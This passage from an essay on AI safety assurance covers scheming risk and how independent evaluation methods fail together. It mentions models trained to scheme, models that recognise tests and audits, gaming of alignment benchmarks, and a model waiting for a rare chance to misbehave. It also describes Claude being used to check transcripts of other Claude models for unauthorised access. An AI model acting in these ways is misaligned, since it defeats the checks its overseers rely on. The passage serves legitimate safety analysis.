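With fewer results, an assessor has fewer connections to worry about. The simplest way to reduce the number of results is to have an agent pick out the most important papers. But the assessor then has to trust the agent's choice of papers, and that choice is hard to check.

Bowkis and colleagues propose a more ambitious version called compactification. From time to time, an agent would produce a small number of new studies meant to capture the findings of a whole body of research. A separate agent would read only these studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The new studies would be scored on how accurate those predictions were, and developers could train agents to raise that score. Human reviewers could then check a few studies closely instead of skimming thousands.

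This would help with volume, but not directly with shared assumptions. If all the original papers assume a false theory, new studies that also assume it will predict their conclusions very well. A single study as strong as all ten papers together, but based on the same theory, would leave the chance of scheming at the same 2.5 per cent. The score could also be misleading if the two agents were copies of one model, because the second might fill in an assumption the first left unstated, which a human reader would miss. Having people make some of the predictions would expose this.

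A study designed to test the shared assumption would be more informative. Researchers could apply the papers' method to ten models deliberately trained to scheme. The method should give a reassuring result for about four of the ten if the theory is true, and for about eight if it is false. If the result is reassuring for four, which is about 46 times as likely if the theory is true, the chance that the theory is false falls from 10 per cent to 0.24 per cent. Together with the original papers, this would put the chance of scheming at about 0.09 per cent, whereas ten more papers of the old kind would have left it at 2.4 per cent.

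The improvement depends on whether the trained models resemble one that started scheming on its own. Researchers could train the ten models in very different ways and see whether the method works on all of them, but they would still have to judge how far the result applies to the model they want to release.

### Different models and methods

A company can also look for kinds of evidence that would fail for different reasons. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits, and explains where each falls short.

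Suppose a second set of ten reassuring papers, based on a model's internal workings, relies on a different theory that also has a 10 per cent chance of being false. If the two theories are false independently, the chance of scheming falls from 2.5 to 0.25 per cent. But if both are false together 5 per cent of the time, instead of the 1 per cent that independence implies, the chance of scheming falls only to 1.2 per cent. Most of the benefit of a second method can therefore disappear if the two methods share a weakness.

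Fixed tests and audits can fail together, because a model that recognises one may recognise the other. Training can also spoil several benchmarks at once. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Monitoring ordinary use avoids part of the problem because the model is not being tested, but it provides little protection against a model that waits for a rare opportunity to misbehave.

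Using agents from several companies would guard against faults specific to one model's weights, but not against errors that all the models learned from the same texts. The results would be more informative if the agents worked separately, with different methods and data, and if people recorded each team's assumptions in advance. If the agents read one another's results first, as the agents in the study of weak teachers did, their agreement would be weaker evidence.

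Outsiders can also help find incidents that a company's own search misses. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for unauthorised access, and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access, which Anthropic noticed in August while collecting material to share with METR. These contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found no further case as serious. The wider search is good evidence that such incidents are rare, but it relied on Claude to recognise misconduct by other Claude models. A different company's model, or people reading a random sample of the transcripts Claude had cleared, could check whether it had overlooked any incidents.
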